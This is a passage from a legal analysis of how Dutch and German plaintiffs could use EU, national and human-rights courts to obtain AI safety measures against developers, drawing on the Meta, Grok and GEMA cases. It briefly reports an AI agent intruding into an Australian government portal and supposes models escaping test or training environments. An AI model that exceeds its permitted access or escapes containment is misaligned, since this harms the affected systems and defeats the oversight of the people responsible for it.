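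EU law restricts that freedom. A judge in The Hague might conclude that the right to life requires an independent test before a powerful model goes on sale, and that the AI Act prevents the Netherlands from imposing one. Article 94 would not solve the problem, because the AI Act is an EU regulation rather than a Dutch statute. The Court of Justice has held since *Internationale Handelsgesellschaft* in 1970 that EU law prevails even over national constitutions.

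The judge cannot rely on the Convention alone to override the AI Act. The EU has not joined the Convention, and in *Åkerberg Fransson* the Court of Justice held that until it does, the Convention is not formally part of EU law. But under Article 52(3) of the Charter, a Charter right that corresponds to a Convention right has at least the same meaning and scope. The judge can therefore restate the objection as one under the Charter and refer it to the Court of Justice. If the Act leaves the Netherlands free to act, the judge can skip this step and proceed as in Urgenda.

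### Why only the Court of Justice can annul the Act

In *Foto-Frost* (1987), the Commission had decided that a German company owed customs duty on imported binoculars made in East Germany. A court in Hamburg doubted that the decision was valid and asked the Court of Justice whether a national court could declare it invalid. The Court answered that national courts may examine an EU act and uphold it, but may not declare it invalid, because otherwise an act might apply in Germany but not in France.

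The rule holds even when invalidity seems obvious. In *Gaston Schul* (2005), a Dutch court wanted to disregard an EU rule on sugar imports because the Court of Justice had already struck down a comparable rule for poultry. The Court of Justice did not allow this. A Dutch or German judge who thinks the AI Act violates the Charter must therefore make a preliminary reference.

The judge first decides that the case depends on a question of EU law, then sets out the facts, the relevant law and the question for the Court of Justice, and suspends the proceedings. The parties, the Member States and the Commission can submit observations to the Court, as can the Parliament and the Council if the validity of a law they adopted is in question. The Court answers the question, and the national judge then decides the lawsuit and must follow that answer. The procedure usually takes about a year and a half,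 which is long compared with the interval between new AI models.

The parties can suggest a reference to the Court of Justice but cannot compel one. A court of last instance must refer a question about the meaning of EU law unless the answer is irrelevant to the case, settled or obvious. In Germany, a party can complain to the constitutional court if a court of last instance applies this duty untenably, because the Basic Law guarantees everyone their lawful judge.

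The question must also arise from a genuine dispute. A foundation could create one by asking a Dutch court to order the state to require independent safety tests. The state would answer that the AI Act forbids it to do so, and the foundation would reply that, if so, the Act violates the Charter. The judge would then need to know whether the Act is valid to decide the claim.

### Why plaintiffs rarely get into the EU courts directly

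Under Article 263 TFEU, a person can ask the EU courts to annul an EU law only if it is of "direct and individual concern" to them. In *Plaumann* (1963), a German importer challenged a Commission decision on the customs duty for clementines. The Court of Justice dismissed the action because anyone could import clementines. A law is of individual concern to an applicant only if it affects them because of characteristics or circumstances that distinguish them from everyone else.

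Climate plaintiffs have tried to get round this rule. In *Carvalho*, families from the EU, Kenya and Fiji argued that the EU's emissions targets were too weak and that warming harmed each of them in a different way. Both EU courts applied the *Plaumann* formula and found the action inadmissible (Pabel, 2025, *The urgent need for climate protection as reflected in supreme court rulings*). The final judgment, in March 2021, also rejected the argument that the right to an effective remedy required a less strict test.

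Under this formula, the more people a danger threatens, the harder it is for any of them to sue. Someone who fears that AI could kill millions is not individually concerned, because her neighbours face the same danger. Article 263 has a more lenient test for some general measures, but not for legislation such as the AI Act. That test might apply if the Commission raised the compute threshold. A resident would still have to show that the change directly affected her own legal position, though it would mainly alter developers' duties. The two-month time limit for challenging the Act itself ended in 2024.

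National courts can reopen the question after that deadline has passed. A company that clearly could have sued in Luxembourg but did not may lose this option. But residents cannot be blamed for missing the deadline, because under *Carvalho* the EU courts would have turned them away.

The indirect route has worked before. In 2014 the Court of Justice annulled the EU directive on storing telephone and internet data after Digital Rights Ireland, an Irish civil liberties group, challenged it in Dublin and thousands of people challenged it in Vienna. In *Test-Achats* (2011), a Belgian consumer organisation's challenge in a national court ended an exception that let insurers charge men and women different premiums.

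### A question about the right to life

A Dutch court might ask:

> Are Articles 1(2) and 55 of the AI Act valid in the light of Articles 2 and 3 of the Charter if they do not require an independent safety test before the release of a model with systemic risk, but prevent a Member State from requiring one?

Article 3 of the Charter protects physical and mental integrity. The foundation would argue that because the EU has taken a protective power away from the Member States, it must provide adequate protection itself. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice accepted that Charter rights can oblige public authorities to protect people as well as to refrain from interfering with them. Article 114(3) TFEU also requires Commission proposals on safety to start from a high level of protection.

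The standard of review makes such a challenge difficult. When the EU legislature has to make political choices and assess complex scientific facts, the Court of Justice normally intervenes only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate. The Court applied a much stricter review in the data storage case, where the EU itself had interfered with privacy on a vast scale. The foundation would instead complain that the EU had done too little about a danger created by others. The Court does not appear to have struck down any EU law for protecting life too weakly.

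The closest precedent is probably *Blaise* (2019). French campaigners had damaged cans of weedkiller containing glyphosate, and the criminal court trying them asked the Court of Justice whether the EU pesticides regulation took enough precautions. One of its objections was that manufacturers supplied the safety studies for their own products. The Court of Justice upheld the regulation. It accepted that the legislature had to respect the precautionary principle, but it found no manifest error, partly because public authorities had to examine the evidence independently before approving a pesticide.

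The foundation could use that reasoning because the AI Act contains no approval stage. The EU institutions would answer that pesticides have well-established tests, while methods for testing frontier models are still changing. They could add that the Act imposes binding duties on developers and gives the Commission powers to enforce them. Those arguments are probably enough for the Act to survive a test of manifest inappropriateness.

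A victory could leave residents worse off for a time. If the Court of Justice annulled Article 55 with immediate effect, developers would be free of its duties before anyone had written stricter ones. The Court can avoid this by keeping the provision in force until the legislature replaces it, as the German judges did with the climate statute.

A narrower success is more likely. The Court of Justice prefers to interpret an EU law so that it complies with the Charter. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian organisation challenged the directive on storing air passengers' data. The Court upheld the directive, but only by reading strict limits into it. It could similarly interpret Article 55 to require outside testing when a model has shown dangerous capabilities. The foundation would then obtain much of what it wanted, even though its challenge to validity had failed.

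### A question about the Commission's duty to act

The same court might also ask about the powers of the Commission:

> Must Articles 88(2), 92 and 93 of the AI Act, read in the light of Article 2 of the Charter, be interpreted as requiring the Commission to evaluate a model when a national authority submits evidence that the model has escaped from a test environment and could endanger lives?

In *T. Port* (1996), a dispute over banana import quotas, the Court of Justice held that a national court may not use a preliminary reference to ask whether an EU institution has unlawfully failed to act. Nor may a national court order interim measures until the institution acts. A national court that refers a question about the AI Act must therefore ask what the Act means, not whether the Commission has broken it.

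It must also matter to the Dutch lawsuit. It would matter if the foundation asked the court to order the government to seek the Commission's help, and the government objected that a request would be pointless. A ruling that the Commission must respond would defeat that objection.

The foundation could rely on the Charter, which always binds the Commission. Under Article 51(2) of the Charter, it creates no new powers for the EU, but the power to evaluate models already exists. The Commission has the stronger argument, because under Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act it "may" act. Sweden won a case in 2015 over missing criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals, but there the legislation required the Commission to adopt the criteria by a fixed date. The AI Act sets no date for evaluating a model, and the Commission must be able to choose which cases to assign its limited staff to.

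The Court of Justice might accept a smaller duty. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), it held that an EU authority with wide discretion must still examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially. On that basis, the Commission could not ignore a serious request from a national authority, but it could decide against an evaluation after reading the evidence and consulting its experts.

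If the Commission did nothing, the Dutch state could sue it for failure to act, since Member States do not have to satisfy the *Plaumann* formula. Dutch animal feed companies once tried to hold the state liable for not bringing such an action. In *ten Kate* (2005), the Court of Justice held that EU law does not oblige a state to sue on behalf of its citizens. National law may impose that obligation, as long as the state keeps some discretion over whether to sue.

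### The German court's reserve powers

The Federal Constitutional Court accepts the primacy of EU law with three reservations. The Charter must generally offer protection essentially equivalent to that of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. EU institutions must not act *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers Germany transferred to them. EU law must not infringe the core of the Basic Law, its "constitutional identity", which includes human dignity.

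The court used such powers on 5 May 2020, when it declared that the European Central Bank had exceeded its own powers in buying government bonds, and that a Court of Justice judgment upholding the programme did not bind Germany. But these powers are unlikely to help a complainant in an AI case. The judges assume that the Charter generally gives protection equivalent to the Basic Law's, and one weak regulation would not disprove that. An infringement of constitutional identity would also be hard to show, because even under the Basic Law the state has wide discretion in deciding how to protect life.

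An *ultra vires* complaint might argue that a law for the internal market cannot prevent Germany from regulating models that nobody sells. The EU's overreach would have to be obvious and significant, and the Court of Justice would normally have to rule first. It would probably be easier to persuade a court that the Act does not cover those models.

Even a successful complaint would only stop an EU rule from applying in Germany. The Bundestag would regain the power to regulate, but the complainant would still have to prove that the Basic Law required it to do so.

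### The European Court of Human Rights

Someone who loses in the national courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights that the state violated the Convention. The complaint must be against a state, because the EU is not a party to the Convention, and the applicant must have standing. Pabel reports that in the 2024 climate cases the judges refused to treat individual Swiss women as victims but allowed their association to complain. A complaint by young people from Portugal failed partly because they had not used the Portuguese courts first. An organisation concerned about AI risk would therefore be wise to join the national case from the start.

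A Member State could defend itself by arguing that it is presumed to comply with the Convention when it does no more than carry out a strict EU obligation. The European Court of Human Rights applied this presumption in *Bosphorus* (2005), where an EU sanctions regulation had required Ireland to impound an aircraft that a Turkish airline leased from Yugoslavia's national airline. The court reasoned that the EU protects fundamental rights in a way comparable to the Convention.

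The presumption does not apply if the state had a choice. Belgium could not rely on it in 2011 after sending an Afghan asylum seeker to Greece, because the EU rules allowed Belgium to examine his application itself. A state may also lose the presumption if its judges refuse to consult the Court of Justice, as France did in 2012 in *Michaud*, a case about lawyers' duty to report money laundering. An applicant can also rebut the presumption by showing that protection was manifestly deficient in the particular case. A man whom France had surrendered to Romania did this in 2021, after French judges had disregarded solid evidence about the prison conditions awaiting him.

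In an AI case, the Netherlands could invoke the presumption against a complaint that it had not licensed models, provided its courts had referred a question to the EU Court of Justice. Even then, the defence might not work. The leading cases concern states that acted because EU law required them to, and it is less clear how the European Court of Human Rights would treat a state that failed to act because EU law prevented it. The presumption would not cover matters left to the Netherlands, such as preparing hospitals for cyberattacks or deciding whether to alert the Commission.

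A plaintiff should therefore ask for a preliminary reference in the national proceedings, even if the Court of Justice is unlikely to rule in the plaintiff's favour. If the national judges refuse, the state may lose the presumption. A refusal without reasons may also violate the right to a fair trial.

The European Court of Human Rights offers no remedy against the Commission's own inaction. In *Connolly* (2008), a dismissed Commission official tried to hold the Member States responsible for how the EU had treated him. The court rejected the complaint because no state had taken part in that treatment.

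That would change if the EU joined the Convention, as the EU Treaty obliges it to do. The Court of Justice rejected a first accession agreement in December 2014, leaving 11 issues for negotiators to resolve, according to FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency. The negotiators reached a new draft in March 2023, and the Commission asked the Court of Justice for its opinion in November 2025. *Between lights and shadows* describes the draft as almost final, except on the EU's foreign and security policy.

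The new agreement would suit AI cases well. A resident could complain against the Netherlands, and the EU could join as a co-respondent if the Netherlands could have avoided the violation only by disregarding EU law. Strasbourg would first give the Court of Justice time to examine the EU rule, if that court had not already done so. According to *EU Accession to the ECHR*, Strasbourg would then hold the Netherlands and the EU jointly responsible. But the EU would assess whether the conditions for joining were met, and its institutions have not agreed on the internal rules for doing so.

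The Court of Justice will hear arguments on the draft accession agreement on 7 and 8 December 2026. Butler (2026) argues in *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession* that the Court should reject it, because Strasbourg should not be allowed to review foreign policy acts that the Court itself cannot review. If the Court approves the agreement, the Member States must agree unanimously in the Council, the European Parliament must consent and every Member State must approve it separately (Council of the EU, 2025). The other members of the Council of Europe must also ratify it, so residents could not bring a complaint against the EU in Strasbourg for some years.

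## What can a court order against a developer in the United States or China?

Suppose a Dutch foundation sues an American developer and the Irish subsidiary that sells its chatbot in Europe. The foundation says the companies skipped an outside safety test that Article 55 of the AI Act requires. It asks the court to make both companies stop offering the model in the Netherlands until an independent laboratory has tested it, and to make the American parent stop training the model's successor in California. A Dutch court could plausibly order the companies to stop offering the model. It would probably refuse to order a halt to the training, and could do little to enforce such an order.

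### The legal basis

The foundation can sue in tort. Under Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, a company acts unlawfully if it breaches a statutory duty or the unwritten duty of care. Article 3:305a lets a foundation bring such a claim to protect other people's similar interests, if its articles of association cover those interests. The foundation must first try to negotiate a settlement. A nonprofit that seeks an order but no damages faces lighter requirements and need not name its supporters.

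EU Directive 2020/1828 also lets qualified organisations bring representative actions against a trader that breaches one of the EU laws listed in an annex, if the breach harms or may harm the collective interests of consumers. *Article 110* of the AI Act added the Act to that list. An organisation seeking an injunction does not have to prove that anyone has suffered a loss or that the company was at fault, which suits a claim about harm that has not yet occurred.

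The directive protects only consumers, though. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes is a consumer, but a patient in a hospital attacked with a model's help has not dealt with the developer. The developer would argue that Article 55 protects the public against systemic risk, which is outside the directive's purpose. The foundation could answer that the list names the whole Act.

In the Netherlands the foundation can avoid this dispute, because Article 3:305a is not limited to consumers. Germany has no equally broad rule. Individuals there must assert their own rights, as the directors who sued BMW did, and most collective claims are reserved for registered consumer associations or, under competition law, for trade associations and competitors. Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code makes a person liable for breaching a statute that protects others. Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions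 relating to copyright* examines whether rights holders could use it to enforce the copyright duties in Article 53. The second part of the analysis argues that unfair competition law can also be used to enforce these duties, because they are in essence product safety rules.

### Do the Commission's exclusive powers shut out private claims?

The developer's best objection is that Article 88 of the AI Act makes the Commission's powers exclusive, though no court has yet decided whether that excludes civil claims. Article 56 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) uses almost the same words to give the Commission "exclusive powers" over the additional duties of very large platforms, yet a Dutch court has enforced one of those duties.

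The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025 that Facebook and Instagram made it hard to choose a feed that does not depend on profiling. The regulator passed part of the complaint to the Commission. With a Dutch election due in October, the group sued Meta in Amsterdam rather than wait for the regulators. In *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement* (Jahangir, 2025), the group's policy lead said that the court had ruled within a week and a half, while the regulators could take months.

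On 2 October 2025 the court found that Meta reset users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (Golunova, 2025) reports that the court called this a prohibited "dark pattern" and ordered Meta to preserve the choices of users in the Netherlands. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the court also found a breach of Article 38, which obliges very large platforms to offer a feed without profiling. The Commission has exclusive powers over this duty.

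Meta said publicly that the matter belonged to the Commission and European regulators, not national courts. The Dutch government disagreed. When a member of parliament asked whether enforcement should be left to the regulator, two ministers answered that public supervision does not rule out civil lawsuits. Their answer, in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Kathmann* (2025), relies partly on Article 90 of the DSA, which added the DSA to the list in Directive 2020/1828. Article 110 of the AI Act adds the AI Act to the same list. The ministers also pointed out that the judge had interpreted an existing European rule rather than invented a stricter Dutch one.

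The comparison is weak in one respect, because the DSA provides for private lawsuits. Its Article 54 gives users a right to compensation, and its Article 82 forbids national courts to contradict a Commission decision on the same matter. The AI Act has no such provisions for models. A developer could also argue that adding the AI Act to the list in Directive 2020/1828 cannot limit Article 88, because the directive leaves the content of the listed laws unchanged.

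The appeal did not settle the question either. Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had breached the DSA and said it would contest that finding in full proceedings. The court of appeal's judgment (Gerechtshof Amsterdam, 2026) therefore deals mostly with urgency and penalties. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

In *Private Enforcement als Innovationshemmnis?*, Sierek examines when EU law obliges Member States to allow private claims for damages, and derives two situations from the case law. In one, the authorities can hardly detect breaches on their own, as the Court of Justice reasoned in *Muñoz*, the case about mislabelled grapes. In the other, the EU rule creates duties between private parties, as it did for car makers and the buyers of diesel cars with illegal emissions software. Sierek thinks many provisions of the AI Act qualify, and his examples include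 Article 53 but not Article 55.

The omission makes sense if a duty to reduce systemic risk is owed to the public as a whole rather than to any particular person. But a developer's internal safety tests are at least as hard for outsiders to check as the label on a box of grapes. The Commission can demand access to a model, but it first has to know what to examine.

Sierek also warns that many private claims under vague new rules could deter companies from lawful conduct. Where public supervision is thorough and the EU law contains no sign of private enforcement, he would let each Member State decide whether to allow such claims. Article 88 is most naturally read as deciding which *authority* enforces Chapter V, and the Amsterdam ruling fits that reading.

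### Which court may hear the case

The foundation must also show that a Dutch court has jurisdiction. The Brussels I Regulation governs this for a defendant based in the EU. An Irish company is normally sued in Ireland, but Article 7(2) also allows a tort claim in the place where the harmful event "occurred or may occur". In *Henkel* (2002), the Court of Justice applied an earlier version of this rule to an Austrian consumer association that wanted to stop a trader from using unfair contract terms, and held that the association did not have to wait for damage.

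The harm may come from an activity in another country. In the 1970s a Dutch nursery sued a French potash mine whose salt had reached the nursery's irrigation water through the Rhine. The Court of Justice held in *Bier* (1976) that the nursery could sue either where the mine discharged the salt or where the salt did its damage.

A court that has jurisdiction only because of local damage may have limited powers. In *Bolagsupplysningen* (2017), an Estonian company asked an Estonian court to make a Swedish trade federation remove false statements from its website. The Court of Justice held that a demand for removal is indivisible because a website is the same everywhere, so only a court that has jurisdiction over all the damage may grant it. By analogy, an Irish developer could argue that only an Irish court may order it to change a model for all its users. An order to stop offering the model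 to Dutch users avoids this problem.

Under the regulation, judges mostly apply their national rules to defendants outside the EU. German courts can hear a tort claim if either the wrongful act or the injury occurred in Germany. Dutch law has a similar rule, and it also lets a court with jurisdiction over one defendant hear closely connected claims against others. A claimant suing the Irish subsidiary in a Dutch court can therefore add its American parent to the case if the claims are closely connected.

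That happened in the Dutch case over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025 Musk announced that users could edit images with Grok on his platform X. A campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in the next eleven days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The companies restricted the feature in January. The Dutch foundation Offlimits, which combats online abuse, considered the restrictions ineffective and sued xAI, the American company X Corp. and the Irish company that runs X in Europe.

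The Amsterdam District Court (2026) accepted jurisdiction over all three, on several grounds:

- For undressed images of real people, it used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows suits against a company where the person whose data it processes lives. xAI's own privacy policy named xAI as responsible for the data of Dutch residents.
- For child sexual abuse material, which can show people who do not exist, it used Article 7(2) of the Brussels I Regulation against the Irish company.
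- For the remaining claims against the two American companies, it used the Dutch rule on connected claims.

The GDPR reasoning is open to challenge because the judge treated Offlimits as the person whose data was at stake, and a foundation has no personal data. An AI safety claim could seldom rely on the GDPR anyway. The rule on connected claims is more useful because it applies whatever the lawsuit is about.

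Bits of Freedom had less success against Meta's other companies, the American parent and the Dutch subsidiary. The first court rejected the claims against them, and Gerechtshof Amsterdam refused to bring the two companies into the appeal. The Irish company's need for its parent's help to change the apps was not a sufficient reason to include them. A plaintiff should therefore name, from the start, every company whose conduct it wants to change and explain what each one does.

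A Chinese developer may have no subsidiary in the EU. Dutch and German tort rules still apply to it, but the foundation must deliver the summons through China's central authority under a 1965 Hague convention, which can take many months. Under certain conditions, the convention lets a court give judgment if six months pass without proof of delivery. The court can take urgent measures sooner.

### Whose law applies

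The Rome II Regulation determines which country's law governs a tort claim. Under the general rule in Article 4, courts apply the law of the country where the damage occurs or is likely to occur, wherever the cause lies. For claims about consumers' collective interests, Article 6 requires the law of the country where those interests are affected. The Court of Justice applied Article 6 in 2016 when an Austrian consumer association sought an injunction against Amazon's contract terms. A Dutch court would therefore apply Dutch law to a danger to people in the Netherlands, even if it comes from a data centre in Texas. If the foundation also wanted to protect people in Brazil, the court might have to apply Brazilian law to that part of the claim.

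The parties can also choose the law. In the Grok case, the judge applied Dutch law because both sides had based their arguments on it. A developer with better advice on this point might have disputed that Dutch law applied.

Article 17 of Rome II helps defendants by requiring the judge to take account, as a matter of fact and where appropriate, of the safety rules in force where the conduct took place. Since 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer that trains its models there could cite its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, though a Dutch judge could still find that it had not been careful enough.

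None of this removes the home-state rule for online services, which might require the foundation to show that Irish law is equally strict.

### How far an order may reach

The Court of Justice considered worldwide orders twice in the autumn of 2019. In *Google v CNIL*, the French data protection authority had fined Google 100,000 euros for removing links only from European versions of its search engine. The Court held that EU law requires removal in all Member States but not worldwide. It added that EU law does not prevent a national authority or court from ordering worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

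A week later the Court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, in which an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to delete a post that called her a "corrupt oaf". The Court held that the e-Commerce Directive does not prevent a national judge from ordering worldwide removal, as long as the order respects international law.

The two judgments permit worldwide orders but do not entitle anyone to one, so a claimant needs a basis in national law. They also concern orders to remove particular content, which intrude on another country much less than an order to stop developing a product would.

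On 26 March 2026, a Dutch judge granted injunctions in the Grok case. xAI may not generate or distribute undressed images of people resident in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and it may not produce, offer or distribute child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. Grok's makers had said that they shared the aims of the foundation Offlimits and had already made such images impossible, but they also argued that nobody could technically guarantee complete success. Three days before the hearing, Offlimits used Grok to make a video of a real man undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had consented.

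The judge issued a narrower order against the American company X Corp. The company does not provide X in the Netherlands, but images of a Dutch woman that circulate in America still harm her at home. The judge therefore barred it from offering Grok on X while Grok keeps making such images. The judge found no jurisdiction over X Corp.'s distribution of images of fictional people outside the Netherlands, because nobody in the Netherlands would be the victim.

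Offlimits (2026) claims that the order works worldwide. Grok does not check where a person in a photograph lives, so Offlimits argues that xAI can only comply by removing the function everywhere. This argument concerns the order's practical effect, since the order itself covers Dutch residents. xAI could try to comply without affecting other users. Meta did something similar when it gave only its Dutch users the feed that the court required.

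The defendants argued that users make the images and that Grok is merely their tool. The judge answered that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is liable for them. A developer whose model helps someone attack a power station would probably raise the same defence. The judge also ruled without waiting for the Commission, which had opened an investigation of X over Grok under the DSA two months earlier. But Offlimits relied on the GDPR and Dutch tort law, so its case does not test the Commission's exclusive powers under the AI Act.

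Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) calls the ruling one of the first on xAI's responsibility for tools that generate such images. A single judge issued the ruling, which is preliminary, and no decision on appeal appears to be public.

### Stopping sales in the Netherlands or training in California

A ban on selling a model in the Netherlands resembles orders that courts already give. The developer can recognise Dutch customers by their accounts, payment details and IP addresses. Some people would evade the block with software that hides their location, but *Google v CNIL* requires only measures that effectively prevent or at least seriously discourage access.

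The only known German judgment against a frontier developer over the contents of its models is also limited to one country. According to CMS's *GEMA v OpenAI*, GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued an Irish and an American OpenAI company in November 2024. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple questions.

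On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I largely found for GEMA against OpenAI. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court granted an injunction, a right to information and damages, but dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this alone was copying, as was each answer that repeated them. OpenAI invoked the copyright exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyse them. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (2025), the judges applied the exception to preparing training material but not to the training itself.

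The injunction in *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics or store them on infrastructure in Germany. An appeal is pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Although the judges found fault with what happened in training, they did not order OpenAI to stop training in the United States or to retrain its models. German copyright applies only within Germany, but it does cover a model stored on a German server. The reasoning could still influence training abroad, because a company that wants to run one model everywhere may prefer to leave the lyrics out.

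The foundation's demand for a halt in California goes much further, but the foundation has a respectable argument that Dutch courts have jurisdiction. If a model can escape during training and damage computers in Rotterdam, the harm "may occur" in the Netherlands, as the harm from the French salt did. The judge in the Grok case also considered it enough that the victims lived in the Netherlands.

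The foundation would have more trouble with the merits. It would have to show that this training run threatens people in the Netherlands, whereas in the earlier cases the salt was already in the water and the images were already on X. The AI Act may not apply to the model before its release, so the foundation would have to rely on the unwritten duty of care. Milieudefensie won a worldwide order against Shell on that basis in 2021, but Shell then had its headquarters in The Hague, and the order was overturned on appeal. International law also gives a court in The Hague reason not to direct a Californian company's research programme, which no court there has done before.

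The Irish subsidiary cannot stop the training either. It sells the service and does not direct its parent's engineers, so only an order against the parent could stop the training.

The foundation could instead ask that neither company offer the successor in the Netherlands until an outside laboratory has tested it. The developer could still train any model in California but would lose Dutch customers if it refused the test. Such an order would give the court some influence over a model that does not yet exist, without regulating what the developer does abroad. It would not reduce the danger of the model escaping during training, which may be what worried the foundation.

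### Dutch penalties and German fines

A Dutch judge can attach a penalty payment (*dwangsom*) to an order. The defendant owes it to the claimant for each day of noncompliance or each breach, usually up to a maximum. When setting the penalty, judges consider the defendant's finances and conduct, and how quickly the maximum would be reached.

The Amsterdam district court set a penalty of 100,000 euros for each day Meta failed to comply, up to 5 million euros, which Meta would have reached in 50 days. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this too weak an incentive and doubled the maximum to 10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for 100 million. In the Grok case, each of the three companies faces a penalty of 100,000 euros a day, up to 10 million euros per company.

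The sums are small for such companies, yet Meta did comply. The appeal court suspended the order until the end of 2025, and Meta says it introduced the changes on 6 January 2026. About 4 per cent of users had to wait until mid-March because, Meta said, it needed to look for technical faults. Meta had claimed the work would take six to twelve months but finished most of it in about three. However, adding a button for a different feed costs far less than losing sales of a frontier model, so an AI developer may be less willing to comply.

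A defendant that cannot possibly comply can ask the court to lift the penalty. That might matter to xAI, which says nobody can guarantee complete success. The claimant must act quickly, because a penalty lapses six months after it falls due.

In Germany, if a defendant does something that a court has forbidden, section 890 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows the court to impose a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation, or detention of up to six months. The court must have threatened the sanction beforehand, and the defendant must be at fault. Fines go to the state. If the court has instead ordered an act that only the defendant can perform, such as giving a laboratory access to a secret model, section 888 limits each coercive fine to 25,000 euros. A German plaintiff is therefore better off asking the court to forbid the release of an untested model than asking it to order the test.

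The Commission's maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover can be far larger than these amounts. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of just over 400 billion dollars for 2025, or very roughly 350 billion euros. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, the maximum would be 0.03 × 350 billion = 10.5 billion euros, about 42,000 times the highest single fine a German court can impose under section 890.

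| Sanction | Maximum | Time in which Alphabet earns it |
|---|---|---|
| German coercive fine, section 888 | €25,000 each | 2 seconds |
| German fine, section 890 | €250,000 per violation | 23 seconds |
| Dutch penalty, with the maximum from the Grok case | €10 million per company | 15 minutes |
| Commission fine under the AI Act | about €10.5 billion | 11 days |

The comparison slightly understates the German sanction, because courts can impose it repeatedly. The fines could grow quickly if courts treated every answer a forbidden model gives to a German user as a separate violation, but they may instead treat a continuing breach as one violation. Dutch judges have no statutory maximum and could set a much higher penalty, but the 10 million euros in both Amsterdam cases suggests they are cautious.

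### Collecting in Ireland, the United States and China

A Dutch judgment against an Irish subsidiary is enforceable in Ireland under the Brussels I Regulation without a new trial. A penalty payment is enforceable there only once the Dutch court has fixed the final amount. German fines can also be enforced in other EU countries, even though they are paid to the German state. In *Realchemie* (2011), the Court of Justice allowed Germany to collect section 890 fines in the Netherlands from a company that had ignored a German patent injunction.

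An American parent company may own assets in Europe that a creditor can seize. Google owns large data centres in the Netherlands, and the foundation could ask a bailiff to seize the company's property or the money that Dutch customers owe it. Enforcement is harder against a developer whose only European assets belong to its subsidiary, because a creditor of the parent cannot normally seize the subsidiary's property.

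In the United States the foundation would need the help of a local court. No treaty obliges American courts to recognise Dutch or German judgments, and most state statutes on foreign judgments cover only orders to pay money. A court may enforce a foreign injunction out of courtesy but does not have to. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. A federal judge in California held the next year that constitutional free speech protection barred enforcement there, though an appeal court later dismissed Yahoo's case without settling that question. In 2017 another federal judge in California blocked enforcement of a Canadian order that required Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide.

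Claimants may find it easier to collect money from a foreign developer than to make it obey an order. California's statute excludes foreign fines and penalties, but in *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016) a federal appeal court let the claimants in a dispute over photographs of Picasso's works use the statute to seek 2 million euros. A French court had awarded the sum because an American art dealer ignored its order. The American judges reasoned that the payment served a private person's interest and did not punish a wrong to the public. A Dutch penalty also goes to the claimant. But the precedent may not help a foundation that sues to protect the whole population, because such a foundation looks more like a public enforcer than the owner of some photographs does.

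Chinese courts can recognise a foreign judgment under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity. A court in Wuhan recognised a German insolvency decision in 2013. Chinese courts refuse recognition if it would violate China's sovereignty, security or public interest, and an order restricting a leading Chinese AI company would invite that objection.

German authorities have already tried to get around this problem. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner concluded that DeepSeek was unlawfully sending users' data to China. She had asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores or meet the legal requirements. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the DSA and left them to decide whether to remove it. A civil court can go further and order intermediaries to act. Dutch courts have required internet providers to block The Pirate Bay,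 a site for illegal downloads, whose operators ignored judgments against them. A similar order could cut off a Chinese chatbot that runs on servers in China, but not a model whose weights people in the Netherlands have already downloaded.

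## What does a state without frontier developers still owe its residents?

In Urgenda, the Dutch state could do what the court asked because the emissions came from Dutch power stations, cars and farms, which the government could tax, regulate or close. A government sued over AI would say it has nothing comparable to close. The models come from companies in the United States and China, so a Dutch or German state might obey every court order without reducing the danger.

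This objection claims both that the state does not cause the danger and that it cannot reduce it. The first claim carries little legal weight. In July 2000 mudslides hit Tyrnauz, a town in the Caucasus, and killed several people. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Budayeva* (2008) that Russia had violated the right to life even though it had not caused the mudslides, because the authorities had not repaired a damaged mud barrier or set up an early warning system.

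The second claim matters much more, because human rights law does not require states to do the impossible. What a state owes its residents depends on what it can do about a danger that starts abroad.

In 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, intruded into an Australian government portal. The incident is good evidence that a model developed in one country can cause harm in another. It does not prove that a model could cause a catastrophe, and a judge would be right to treat these as separate claims.

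### Why a small share did not excuse the Netherlands or Switzerland

The Netherlands emits about half a per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. The state argued in Urgenda that a somewhat larger Dutch reduction would make no real difference to the climate. The Supreme Court rejected this for three reasons:

- Under the UN climate convention and the general rule against harming other countries, each state is responsible for its own part of the problem.
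- The world can emit only a limited amount more, so every reduction helps and none is negligible.
- If one state could excuse itself by pointing to its small share, so could the others, and no state would be accountable.

The German Constitutional Court took a similar view in Neubauer, although Germany's share was only about 2 per cent.

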